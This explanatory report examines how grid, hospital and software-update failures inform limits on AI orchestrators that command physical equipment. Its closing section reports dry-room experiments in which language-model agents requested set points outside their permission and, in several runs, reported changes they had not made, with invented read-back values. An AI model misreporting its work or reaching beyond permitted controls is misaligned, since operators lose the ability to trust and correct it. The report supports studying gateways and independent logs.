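Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a stated amount of power, measured in megawatts (MW), and held enough reserve to cover it. This makes the grid the clearest working example of a consequence limit. The code for autonomous ships gives no comparable figure for how many ships may fail together. An orchestrator complicates grid planning because thousands of small devices under its command can fail at once, with the same effect as losing a very large power station.

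### The N-1 rule

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second because the wires store almost no energy. Operators cannot prevent every breakdown, so they follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements in service to keep working after it loses any one of them, including the largest. An element might be a generator, a transformer, a line or a cable to another country.

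For power lines, the rule limits how much they may carry before any of them fails. Suppose three identical lines supply a city and each can carry 1,000 MW. If they carried 3,000 MW between them and one failed, its share would shift to the other two at once and overload both. The operator therefore keeps the total at or below 2,000 MW. After a failure, the operator prepares for the next one by cutting the total to 1,000 MW. If a second line fails before the operator has done this, the city may lose power.

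For generators, the rule determines how much reserve capacity the grid keeps. When a power station disconnects, demand exceeds supply, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value of 50 hertz (Hz), or 60 Hz in North America. The heavy rotors of the remaining generators slow slightly and release some of their stored energy, an effect called inertia. This gives batteries and other power stations a few seconds to raise their output. If the frequency still falls too far, relays automatically disconnect some customers to protect the rest of the grid.

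The initial speed of the fall depends on the size of the loss and the energy in the rotors:

Hz per second = (power lost × normal frequency) / (2 × stored energy)

NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) applies this to Great Britain, where NESO runs the electricity system. NESO wants the frequency to change by no more than 0.5 Hz per second, because a faster change can make small generators disconnect. After a loss of 1.8 gigawatts (GW), the grid needs 90 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s) of stored energy to stay within that limit, because (1.8 × 50) / (2 × 90) = 0.5. Losing the generator would also remove about 12 GVA.s, so the grid needs 102 GVA.s before the failure.

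### The planning figures in Europe and Great Britain

| Grid | Planning figure | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 3,000 MW, as a shortage or a surplus | The "reference incident" in EU law, roughly two large nuclear reactors |
| Great Britain | 1,800 MW | The largest single loss that NESO expects in future |

The European figure comes from a 2017 EU regulation, quoted by CNMC, Spain's competition and energy regulator. A surplus matters as well as a shortage, because the frequency rises if a large customer or an export cable suddenly disconnects. Historically, operators chose 3,000 MW as the worst combination of outages they expected, according to *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), from Italy's energy regulator, ARERA. This figure is somewhat stricter than N-1 because it allows for two large units failing together.

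European transmission operators sized their fastest reserve to match the reference incident of 3,000 MW. Their association, ENTSO-E, argued in its *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* that this amount had proved sufficient and that the data for a more elaborate calculation were hard to estimate. The regulation also lets operators calculate the reserve from probabilities, aiming for it to fall short no more than once in 20 years. According to ENTSO-E's *SAFA Policy on Load Frequency Control and Reserves* (2025), the operators amended the reserve-sizing article of their common agreement in December 2025, so they may now hold a different amount.

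Britain's version of the same law, *Article 153 FCR dimensioning*, does not set the reserve at a fixed number of megawatts. Operators may base it on the largest imbalance that an instantaneous change could cause, such as the loss of one generating unit. NESO's 1,800 MW allows for units bigger than any now running, including the two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point.

Neither figure protects against everything. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in Britain, and an offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators disconnected at almost the same time. The operator had prepared for a loss of 1,000 MW, but the grid lost nearly twice that. The event affected more than one million customers, and Britain began assessing its frequency risks every year afterwards, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026).

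NESO still does not pay for full protection against simultaneous failures. Full protection would need far more fast-acting reserve than the market can supply, and NESO judges it poor value for customers. Under NESO's 2025 proposals, managing frequency risk would cost about £173 million a year. NESO estimates that about once in 30 years the frequency would then fall to 48.8 Hz, the level at which automatic disconnection of customers begins. The proposals include lowering the minimum stored energy from 120 to 102 GVA.s, which would save £96 million a year. In spring 2026, NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report (FRCR)* page listed the proposals as awaiting a decision by Ofgem, the energy regulator.

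The once-in-30-years estimate depends on how often separate units fail together. An orchestrator that commanded many units would add a new cause of simultaneous failure, which would not appear in past records. NESO could treat all the units under the orchestrator's command as a single element, but only if it knew which units those were.

### CIP-002: duties that grow with capacity

In North America, a mandatory cybersecurity standard, CIP-002, already requires owners to assess how much of the grid each control system can affect. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standard, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves it for the United States. Owners rate each system as high, medium or low impact according to the harm its loss or misuse could cause. The rating determines which other security standards apply, such as those for remote logins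 and for testing software changes.

These are the main thresholds in NERC's *CIP-002-8 — Cyber Security — BES Cyber System Categorization* (2024). The generation thresholds apply within a single interconnection, meaning a grid that runs at one shared frequency.

| What one control centre or system covers | Threshold | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control centre that balances supply and demand in an area | 3,000 MW of generation | High |
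| Control centre that balances supply and demand in an area | 1,500 MW of generation | Medium |
| Control centre of a company that operates generators | 1,500 MW | Medium |
| Control system shared by several generating units at one plant | Could affect 1,500 MW within 15 minutes | Medium |
| Control centre for transmission lines | More than 6,000 points | Medium |
| Automatic disconnection of customers under a common control system | 300 MW | Medium |

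A line's points depend on its voltage. A line of 300 to 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300 points, and a line of 100 to 199 kilovolts counts for 250. A centre therefore passes the threshold with five of the higher-voltage lines or 25 of the lower-voltage ones. Some centres that mainly serve local customers may leave certain lines out of the count.

The threshold for equipment that disconnects customers is 300 MW, a fifth of the 1,500 MW threshold for generation. This equipment is the grid's last protection against collapse, and a mistake could leave it inactive when the frequency falls or cut off customers for no reason. The lower threshold follows the same logic as the process industry's stricter rules for shutdown systems. Many of the relays that disconnect customers measure the frequency themselves and need no central command. An orchestrator that could change their settings would expose them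 to the failures they guard against.

None of these thresholds caps how much power a control centre may direct. It may direct 100,000 MW if its owner meets the duties for high-impact systems, and PJM, the largest US grid operator, directs more than that. But the rule for shared plant systems rewards separation. Suppose a plant has four 500 MW units. A single control system for all four can affect 2,000 MW and is rated medium. If the owner instead uses two unconnected systems, each controlling two units, neither can affect more than 1,000 MW, so neither meets the threshold. An orchestrator with authority over both could affect all 2,000 MW within 15 minutes, so the owner would probably have to rate it as medium.

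FERC approved this version of the standard in March 2026. It cannot take effect before another revision, CIP-002-7, but generation control centres already faced the same 1,500 MW threshold under an older version, CIP-002-5.1a, according to POWER Magazine. Under the new version, a transmission owner has a control centre if it can control equipment at two or more locations, even if another company has the authority to give the orders, according to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). The same test would suit an orchestrator that its owner describes as only an adviser.

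The standard's weakness is that it covers only the bulk electric system (mainly large power stations and high-voltage lines) and certain protective equipment on local networks. FERC (2026) has approved stronger protection for low-impact systems, which helps smaller sites on the bulk system but does not extend the standard to home batteries.

### 200,000 batteries under one orchestrator

Suppose a company sells home batteries that can each charge or discharge at 10 kilowatts, and one orchestrator controls 200,000 of them. Together they can supply 2 gigawatts (GW). The orchestrator charges them when electricity is cheap and discharges them when it is expensive. A rule limiting each orchestrator to one domain would allow this, because all of the batteries do the same job.

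One afternoon the batteries are all charging at full power, which adds 2 GW to demand. The orchestrator receives a false price and tells every battery to discharge at once. The grid loses 2 GW of demand and gains 2 GW of supply, a swing of 4 GW. That is a third more than the European planning figure of 3,000 MW and more than twice the British figure of 1,800 MW. A fleet of 150,000 such batteries would be enough to reach the European figure, and 90,000 would reach the British one.

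In Great Britain, with 120 GVA·s of stored energy, the frequency would start rising at about 0.83 Hz per second, well above NESO's limit of 0.5. The larger continental grid would respond more slowly, but its fastest reserve would cover only 3 of the 4 GW. Either grid would be in a condition its operators had not planned for. A blackout would not necessarily follow, because operators also have slower reserves, some batteries would already be full and no longer charging, and power stations can reduce their output.

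Germany's rules once required solar installations to disconnect if the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while there were few of them, but by 2011 a brief surplus of power could have made several gigawatts disconnect at once, causing a severe shortage. From 2012, Germany made the owners of roughly 300,000 installations change the setting. No one was controlling the installations remotely, but because they shared a setting, they could all disconnect together as if they were one enormous power station.

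The battery example also shows that a limit has to account for the full swing a fleet can cause. A cap of 2,000 MW on the capacity of any one fleet would seem to fit within the European planning figure, yet it would permit the 4 GW swing. A cap of 1,500 MW would keep the swing within 3,000 MW, but would leave no reserve for a power station that failed at the same time.

Dividing the fleet among four orchestrators would reduce each one's largest swing to 1 GW, which would help if one of them crashed or an attacker took it over. But if all four used the same price forecast and made the same decision at the start of the hour, the grid operator would still see a swing of 4 GW.

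Slowing the commands down may be a better remedy. If the batteries switched gradually over ten minutes, the balance would move by less than 7 MW per second, and power stations could adjust. British regulations from 2021 already require new home car chargers to wait for a random delay, normally of up to ten minutes, before responding to many kinds of signal. The delay works best inside each charger or battery, where a faulty orchestrator cannot remove it. Batteries that provide emergency reserve would need an exemption, because they have to respond within about a second.

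Those exceptions create another problem. NESO buys around 2,000 MW of fast-acting reserve at a time, mostly from batteries. If the orchestrator in the example had also sold 500 MW of reserve from the same fleet, its mistake would both cause the emergency and remove a quarter of that reserve. Engineers analysing the risks of a process plant could not count protection that would fail in this way. A grid operator could likewise refuse to count a fleet's reserve as protection against failures that the fleet's own orchestrator might cause.

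### Who can reach Europe's solar inverters

The battery company is invented, but companies with comparable reach exist. Every solar installation has an inverter, which converts direct current from the panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Most new inverters connect to the internet so the manufacturer can monitor them and send updates. Installers and energy traders may have access too.

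*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a DNV study commissioned by the trade association SolarPower Europe, estimates how much power these companies could affect. It assumes that each manufacturer could reach 70% of the inverters it had installed. On that basis, seven manufacturers could each manipulate more than 10 GW of generation in Europe in 2023, and 13 could each manipulate more than 5 GW. Huawei, the largest, shipped 114 GW of inverters to Europe from 2015 to 2023, 70% of which is about 80 GW.

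These estimates are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. The 70% is an assumption, and DNV also assumed that anyone with remote access could change settings and install software. Solar panels produce nothing at night and rarely reach full output across a whole continent. But a tenth of Huawei's 80 GW is 8,000 MW, still well above 3,000 MW.

DNV then simulated the effect on the grid and concluded that a targeted attack on 3 GW of inverters could have significant effects. It kept the detailed results confidential, so outsiders cannot check which conditions produce those effects. The public summary is fairly reassuring about a simple loss of power. When two French nuclear power stations disconnected together in 2023, removing 2.66 GW, the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, far above the level at which customers lose power.

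DNV was more worried about voltage. Besides ordinary power, an inverter can supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but raises or lowers the local voltage. If an attacker made many inverters switch rapidly between supplying and absorbing it, the voltage could swing enough to make nearby generators and substations disconnect to protect themselves. Each disconnection might cause others. DNV could not determine how well the grid's normal voltage controls would counteract these swings.

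SolarPower Europe published the study on 29 April 2025, the day after a blackout in Spain and Portugal in which rising voltage disconnected one group of generators after another. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. The early disconnections totaled 2 to 3 GW, less than the reference incident, so a planning figure in megawatts did not reflect the danger. A limit in megawatts on what an orchestrator may control would have the same gap unless it also covered reactive power and the equipment's location.

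DNV found that existing EU rules place most security duties on the operators of large plants. Households with rooftop solar panels are not professional operators, and a manufacturer with remote access to a million of their systems may not count as one either. The study therefore recommends that the EU regulate anyone who can remotely control more than a critical amount of capacity, which would be close to applying the logic of CIP-002 to small devices. The study also recommends that companies outside the EU and other trusted jurisdictions should not be able to control fleets above the threshold, whether by direct command or software update.

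Including updates is sensible, because an update can contain a command that takes effect months later. DNV looked only at solar inverters and any attached batteries, not at car chargers, heat pumps or wind farms. If a threshold applied to each type separately, an orchestrator that controlled all of them could stay under it for each type but exceed it in total.

### Lithuania's restriction on remote access

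Lithuania has gone further than recommendations and passed a law. In November 2024 its parliament voted 79 to one, with six abstentions, to block Chinese companies from remotely accessing the controls of solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kW, according to LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access* (2024). The energy ministry counted more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above that size.

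The law applies to companies from any country that Lithuania's security strategy lists as a threat. It bars them from remotely changing how much power a plant produces or switching the plant on or off, as ESMC's *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China* explains. ESMC represents European solar manufacturers, which compete with the Chinese companies and had campaigned on the issue.

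New plants had to comply from 1 May 2025 and existing ones by 1 May 2026, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024). *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026) reports that grid operators can now disconnect solar plants that do not comply. Disconnection is a practical means of enforcement that most rules on software lack.

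Owners may still buy and install Chinese inverters. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* says that the law restricts only the manufacturer's access for updates, maintenance and settings changes, and that a third party may do this work instead. The third party acts as a human command gateway and could refuse a suspicious instruction. It offers less protection against a flaw hidden in an update, because few maintenance companies could find one in the manufacturer's code. If one maintenance company served most of the 1,000 farms, it would become a new shared component.

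The law has two gaps as a way of limiting reach. It restricts who may control a plant but not how much one company may control, so a Lithuanian orchestrator could command every solar farm in the country. It also exempts small devices regardless of their number. All 200,000 batteries in the earlier example would fall below the 100 kW threshold, although together they could do far more damage than any plant the law covers. A threshold for the combined capacity under one controller would close both gaps. Enforcing it would require a register of who can command what, including companies that only send updates.

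Germany is trying a different arrangement, which DNV describes as a possible model for Europe. Commands for devices such as car chargers to use less power pass through a secure smart-meter system run by the local grid operator or an authorised company. A regulated operator can therefore check commands before they reach homes. The system itself would need protection, since it could reach all of those homes.

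The EU has used funding limits instead of access rules. It has decided to stop funding solar and storage projects that use Chinese inverters. The association SolarPower Europe has complained that the decision lacks clarity (Norman, 2026). Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for a delay, but in September the European Commission kept to its deadline of 1 November (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026). The decision may reduce the share of new projects with Chinese equipment, but it doesn't affect the inverters already on roofs. It could also increase the reach of the remaining suppliers, because fewer companies would meet the same demand.

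### Advice and commands in 2026

Most of the AI projects that grid authorities describe in 2026 produce analysis or advice. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies, which determine whether a new power station or large customer can safely connect. "Manage" could mean either giving advice or issuing commands. Engineers have months to find an AI mistake in an interconnection study before construction starts, while an operator has perhaps a few minutes to catch one in real-time support.

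Department of Energy officials also say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). This modeling doesn't require authority over equipment, and it could make consequence limits more accurate by revealing losses that planners had missed.

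Power plant suppliers want AI to do more. In *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026), Mark Robens of Siemens Energy argues that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected data. Siemens Energy and Honeywell both sell control systems and take similar views.

For decades, grids have used a conventional central program, called automatic generation control, to send power stations new targets every few seconds. It follows a fixed formula, so engineers can calculate in advance the largest change it will command. They could not do this for a language model with the same permissions unless a command gateway limited the size and speed of its changes.

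Software already operates with less human oversight at the edge of the grid. Companies combine home batteries, car chargers and other devices into "virtual power plants" and send them commands automatically, in some cases using machine learning to predict prices and demand. No operator approves each command, because there are too many and each has little effect. A trading program that controls gigawatts of power may therefore receive far less scrutiny than an AI adviser in a national control room.

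Bad advice from an AI can still affect a large area. Suppose an AI tool misreads the weather, overestimates how well the wind will cool the three lines into the city, and tells their operator that the lines can safely carry 2,500 MW. The operator agrees, and nothing goes wrong until one line fails and the other two overload. The AI's mistake removed the protection that the N-1 rule should have provided. Control rooms already run conventional programs that simulate the failure of each line in turn. Running that simulation on every AI proposal would catch the mistake, provided the program took its line limits from a separate source.

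## Hospitals: separated power, connected buildings and a shared software failure

Hospitals must plan for grid failure because some patients would die within minutes without electricity. US codes therefore require hospitals to divide their emergency power into parts and keep some of the wiring physically separate. Ventilation rules mostly set the result each room must achieve, so an orchestrator could break them without touching any equipment it had been told to leave alone.

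### Three branches of emergency power

NFPA 99, the Health Care Facilities Code, sorts spaces by what a power failure would do to a patient. *Electrical Design of Healthcare Facilities* (2026), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, lists four risk categories, from major injury or death down to no effect. Spaces in the most serious category need at least two independent power sources and three separate branches of emergency power. The National Electrical Code covers the installation.

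| Branch | Some of what it supplies | How power returns | Wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life safety | Escape lighting, exit signs, alarms, emergency communications | Automatically, within 10 seconds | Apart from the critical branch and everything else |
| Critical | Patients' beds, coronary care, emergency treatment areas, nurse call | Automatically, within 10 seconds | Apart from the life safety branch and everything else |
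| Equipment | Medical suction and compressed air, smoke control, major ventilation | After a delay or by hand, for some loads | May share channels with ordinary wiring |

EC&M's *NFPA 99 and the NEC* gives the 10-second limit, using an older name, the emergency system, for the first two branches together. Section 517.31(C) of the 2020 electrical code, reprinted on the website of the electrical equipment maker Leviton, requires life safety and critical wiring to be "entirely independent of all other wiring and equipment". The two may not enter the same channels, boxes or cabinets, so a fire in one cable channel should not cut power to both the exit lights and the intensive care unit. The code allows exceptions where the circuits have to meet, such as inside a transfer switch or an emergency light with two supplies.

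The code also allows only systems essential to life safety to connect to the life safety branch, according to Health Facilities Management, a trade magazine. An inspector can enforce this rule without counting how many systems any one controller runs.

### The equipment that all three branches share

Each branch has at least one transfer switch. When normal power fails, an automatic switch detects the loss, signals the generator to start and connects its branch once the generator is ready. Some heavy loads are connected later so that the generator does not pick up everything at once. NIH includes ventilation for surgery and isolation rooms among these delayed loads. Engineered Systems, another trade magazine, says that these rooms must meet their ventilation and pressure requirements continuously during an outage. Taken literally, that rules out any delay, because the fans stop when power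 fails.

Small hospitals may use one transfer switch for several branches if the maximum demand is 150 kilovolt-amperes or less. This resembles a consequence limit, because the code allows a shared component where it serves a small load.

Larger hospitals have separate switches for their electrical branches, but the branches often rely on the same generators. Electrical Contractor reports that every hospital in the area lost both normal and emergency power during and just after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. That may be an overstatement, but flooding did disable backup power at several New Orleans hospitals. Running cables in separate channels does not keep the power on if water reaches the generator or switchgear that feeds them all.

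An orchestrator with authority over the generators would be another shared point of failure. A hospital might give it that authority so that it could run the generators when electricity is expensive. But if the orchestrator used up the fuel, or left a generator out of automatic mode after a test, all three branches could fail in the next outage. The hospital could instead let it read the fuel level and test results, and leave starting and switching to the existing controls.

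### Why air pressure matters

Air should flow out of an operating room to keep corridor germs away from open wounds, and into an isolation room to keep measles or tuberculosis out of the corridor. Fans create the outward flow by supplying slightly more air to the room than they remove, and the inward flow by supplying slightly less.

The main US standard for hospital ventilation is Standard 170, from the engineering society ASHRAE. Its 2017 edition requires operating rooms to stay at positive pressure to all adjoining spaces "at all times", according to ASHRAE's *Interpretation IC 170-2017-12*. CDC's *Guidelines for Environmental Infection Control in Health-Care Facilities* (2003) gives a minimum pressure difference for operating rooms of 0.01 inches of water (2.5 pascals), about one forty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure.

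*Which Hospital Spaces Require Pressurization?*, from the pressure-sensor maker Setra, gives the same minimum for rooms that need positive or negative pressure, and says most hospitals run at two or three times that. For isolation rooms, Medical Construction & Design gives a recommended difference of 0.05 inches, five times the minimum.

The rules also cover how often the fans replace a room's air. CDC's 2001 table requires at least 15 air changes an hour in operating rooms and 12 in isolation rooms. More recent editions of Standard 170 require 20 in operating rooms. Moving, heating and cooling this air takes a lot of energy, so ventilation is an obvious target for an energy-saving agent.

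The 2025 edition of ASHRAE's energy standard requires some of those savings. Hospitals must reduce ventilation or relax temperatures in certain rooms, including operating rooms, when nobody is using them, according to Health Facilities Management's *ASHRAE Standard 90.1 introduces new energy-saving requirement*. To stay ready for emergencies, a hospital may exempt two zones of each type or a quarter of them, whichever is greater. A hospital with 12 operating rooms, each its own zone, could keep three at full ventilation even when they are empty.

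The requirement applies only in states that adopt that edition. The federal Medicare programme still enforces the 2008 edition of Standard 170. Where the applicable edition does not permit reduced ventilation, a hospital may install the controls without using them. ASHE (2025), the association for hospital engineers, warns that authorities enforce different editions. An orchestrator running a chain of hospitals could therefore send the same command to two similar operating rooms and comply with the rules in only one.

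It would also need to know whether a room is empty. Medical Construction & Design suggests using a master light switch as one signal, and strongly recommends consulting nurses about when a room counts as empty. Surgical teams often dim the lights for keyhole surgery, so a system that assumed a dark room was empty could reduce ventilation during an operation.

### One fan command in two rooms

Suppose electricity is expensive on a hot afternoon, so an orchestrator slows some fans by 25%. Fan power falls roughly with the cube of speed, so a fan at 75% of full speed uses only about 42% of its full-speed power. The orchestrator can slow the supply fans, the extract fans or both.

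In this invented hospital, an operating room normally receives 20 air changes an hour and its extract fan removes 16. The other four leave through gaps around the door. An isolation room receives 10 and its extract fan removes 12, so two come in from the corridor. For simplicity, we assume that airflow falls in proportion to fan speed and that nothing in the rooms compensates.

| Command | Flow at the operating room door | Flow at the isolation room door |
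|---|---|---|
| None | 4 out | 2 in |
| Slow the supply fans | 1 in | 4.5 in |
| Slow the extract fans | 8 out | 1 out |
| Slow both | 3 out | 1.5 in |

Slowing the supply fans draws corridor air into the operating room, while slowing the extract fans pushes the isolation room's air into the corridor. Each command also strengthens the correct flow in the other room, so an orchestrator that checked only that room could conclude that the change was an improvement.

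Slowing both keeps the air moving in the right directions, but the isolation room now gets only nine air changes an hour, below the minimum of 12. Flow through a gap varies roughly with the square root of the pressure difference, so cutting the flow to three-quarters also cuts the pressure difference to about 56%. A room that started at the minimum of 2.5 pascals would fall to 1.4, while one that started at twice the minimum would stay just above it.

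CDC's guidelines already prohibit energy-saving systems from upsetting the pressure relationship between room and corridor or reducing air changes below the minimum. They do allow fewer air changes in an empty room, provided the air keeps flowing in the same direction and the full rate returns whenever someone uses the room.

Many hospitals have room controllers that would counteract the orchestrator's command by opening or closing dampers to restore the pressure difference, but only while the fans have spare capacity. A pressure monitor by the door may also raise an alarm. Opening the door briefly removes the pressure difference too, and under the guidelines any alarm should allow for this. An alarm-sorting agent, like those in Forge Cognition and Willow, might learn to dismiss pressure alarms because most come from open doors.

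As with the refinery heater, a command gateway would need current readings, in this case the pressure in each affected room. It should restore the previous fan speeds if the pressure in any room approached its limit. A domain limit would not help, since every fan in the example is in the ventilation domain.

### What hospital AI platforms control

John Riggi, cybersecurity adviser to the American Hospital Association (AHA), has listed the building functions where hospitals might integrate AI: energy control, HVAC, life-safety systems, door access, physical security and alarms. He was explaining how hospitals could use the December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, not describing existing installations. Still, the list covers almost every building system in a hospital, including the life-safety systems that the electrical code isolates most strictly.

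Most software sold for hospital "command centres" manages patient flow, meaning the movement of patients through admission, treatment and discharge. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore opened an early centre of this kind with GE in 2016. The software typically predicts who will go home, matches patients to beds, and warns staff when the emergency department is filling up. It may change a schedule or send a porter a job, but it is not authorised to operate a ventilation fan or a circuit breaker.

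Building software does have that authority in some hospitals, usually over a narrower area than the phrase "command centre" suggests. R-Zero's software, for example, can adjust ventilation by itself, but the hospital savings R-Zero reported in 2026 came from administrative areas, where a mistake is more likely to make people uncomfortable than ill. Hospitals have published little evidence of one AI agent controlling ventilation, power and doors in areas where they treat patients.

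The two kinds of software may still affect each other. A building system can use the list of operations to work out when a theatre should be empty, and a bed-management system records when a patient has left. Using these records to save energy seems sensible, and they are often more reliable than a ceiling sensor.

Suppose a patient with tuberculosis leaves an isolation room and the bed-management software correctly marks the room vacant. An orchestrator then cuts the ventilation from 12 air changes an hour to four. The room still contains infectious particles, and the cleaner has instructions to wait 23 minutes before going in without a respirator. The CDC calculates that removing 99% of airborne particles takes 23 minutes at 12 air changes an hour and 69 minutes at four. By the same formula, about 22% would remain when the cleaner walked in, instead of 1%. The real figures would probably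 be worse, because the calculation assumes that the air mixes perfectly.

The orchestrator had accurate data but lacked the information that an empty isolation room still needs full ventilation for a while. The patient-flow software sent no commands to equipment, so a rule based only on actuation authority would not cover it. The remedy is a fixed delay in the ventilation controls that the orchestrator cannot shorten.

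### How one update crashed 8.5 million computers

Hospitals also share software with one another, and with airlines, banks and emergency call centres. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers in all of these at once.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the entire computer instead of one program. The company occasionally releases a new version of Falcon, but much more often it sends out small files that describe new attack patterns to look for.

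The fault began in February 2024, when a new version added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definition file listed 21 inputs for this feature, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first. The first pattern file went out on 5 March and three more followed in April, but they all accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never looked for it.

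One of the new patterns sent on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st input. The list held only 20 inputs, so the program tried to read memory beyond its end and crashed Windows. Because Falcon's kernel component loads early in start-up, many computers crashed again when they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand.

Several checks could have caught the error:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
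|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases accepted any value for the 21st input |
| Stress test of the new feature | It also used a pattern that matched any value |
| Validator for new pattern files | It relied on the definition file and expected 21 inputs |
| Check inside the program | The program did not confirm that the 21st item existed |
| Gradual release | CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages |

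The validator is the most useful comparison for a command gateway. It was separate software meant to reject bad files, but it checked them against the same incorrect definition. A gateway that used the orchestrator's description of the equipment could approve a harmful command for the same reason. The gateway should instead take its limits from the equipment or from engineers' records.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Only Windows computers that ran version 7.11 or later of its software and were online during that period could receive the file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were still widespread because many of the organisations that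 used CrowdStrike ran critical services.

A staged release would have greatly reduced the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed before the company withdrew it. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them.

Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the update. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and by 29 July the number of its Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

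### The effect on hospitals

AHA's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), an advisory issued that day, reports that the outage affected hospitals very unevenly. Some saw little or no effect. Others had problems with medical technology, communications or outside suppliers, and delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients. Failures at local emergency call centres also affected hospitals, so a hospital could be disrupted even if it did not use CrowdStrike's software.

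Researchers at the University of California San Diego later measured the disruption in a peer-reviewed study published in *JAMA Network Open* in July 2025. They scanned the parts of US hospital networks that are visible from the internet and looked for services that disappeared around the time of the update. They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). They classified 239 of the 1,098 services that went offline as directly involved in patient care, such as access to health records.

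A scan from outside cannot reach most of a hospital's internal systems, so the study may have missed many failures. It may also have counted failures that had other causes. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks used its software, and pointed to a separate Microsoft cloud outage at about the same time. The study did not measure harm to patients, so 34% is only an estimate of how many hospitals had a visible disruption.

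Separate power branches could not have prevented any of this. Two computers on different branches would both have had electricity and still crashed if they had received the file. The hospital codes protect against faults that spread through wiring, but this fault spread through an update service the computers shared.

The faulty file was ordinary configuration data, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the AI that Falcon uses to detect attacks, so the failure is not evidence about AI judgment. The computers also failed visibly, so staff knew at once that they had to switch to paper and other backup procedures, whereas an orchestrator that wrongly slowed an extract fan might leave every screen looking normal.

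It does show how a supplier can disable many organisations without authority over any of their equipment. Falcon protected computers and commanded no domains in a hospital, so a domain limit would have allowed it everywhere. Limiting how many hospitals could receive an update in the same hour would have addressed the danger.

CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on the main program, but that choice did not delay the pattern files, so cautious hospitals were only partly protected. An orchestrator's supplier could create the same gap. A hospital might test each new AI model for a month before using it, while the supplier changed the model's instructions, available commands or temperature limits overnight. Those changes can affect how the orchestrator runs a fan as much as a new model can, so the hospital would need to be able to delay them too.

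## Experiments with language models that operate equipment

Few researchers have let a language model run real building equipment for long. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Only four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use in a working building. The reviewers judged none ready for industry to adopt now. About half concerned computer simulations of buildings, which do not require an AI to send commands to equipment.

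Experiments from later in 2026 are also small, but some record individual commands and so give the first direct evidence of what a command gateway catches and lets through.

### An agent in a dry-room plant

Some factories, such as those that make lithium batteries, need rooms with extremely dry air. The Korea Institute of Energy Research has a test plant that supplies such air to a chamber. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change the plant's set points, but only through a single write path that checked every command.

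In each of 14 live runs, the agent had one goal and could change one set point. In eight runs, it had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly less dry by adjusting a humidity set point. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6°C by adjusting the temperature of the supply air, which could range from 15 to 21°C.

The agents reached the target band in all eight humidity runs, within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and in four of the six temperature runs, in about an hour. The two failed runs began with the chamber unusually warm after other experiments, so the target may have been out of reach. Joo and Kim did not have an operator or a conventional controller attempt the same tasks. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* compared a language model with a conventional controller on a small laboratory rig with two heaters, and the model performed about as well.

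The dry-room agents sent 61 commands to the gateway, which refused 25. Of the refused commands, fifteen named a set point that the agent had no permission to change, nine would have exceeded a limit on the total change, and one would have changed a value too much at once. The agents had to learn the permitted set point and the limits from refusals, so an agent with better instructions would probably have fewer commands refused.

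Eleven of the 15 forbidden requests were to change the chilled-water set point. These requests made engineering sense, because the plant's documentation advises adjusting the set point together with the supply-air temperature. An agent that understands how systems affect one another may try to control more of them than its owner intended.

The agents were less reliable at reporting their work than at controlling the equipment. In at least four runs, they reported changes they had not made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes in that time, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back from the plant. Operators therefore need a log that the agent does not write.

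Joo and Kim also tested four models on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records. When given only the names and units of the measurements, the models avoided the most tempting mistake in 60% of trials. Adding a description of the plant raised this to 80%, with most of the gain on tasks whose answers were in the description. The description was about 45,000 characters long, so ten similar plants might need 450,000. Searchable documents were a poor substitute for the description because most of the models rarely looked up the details.

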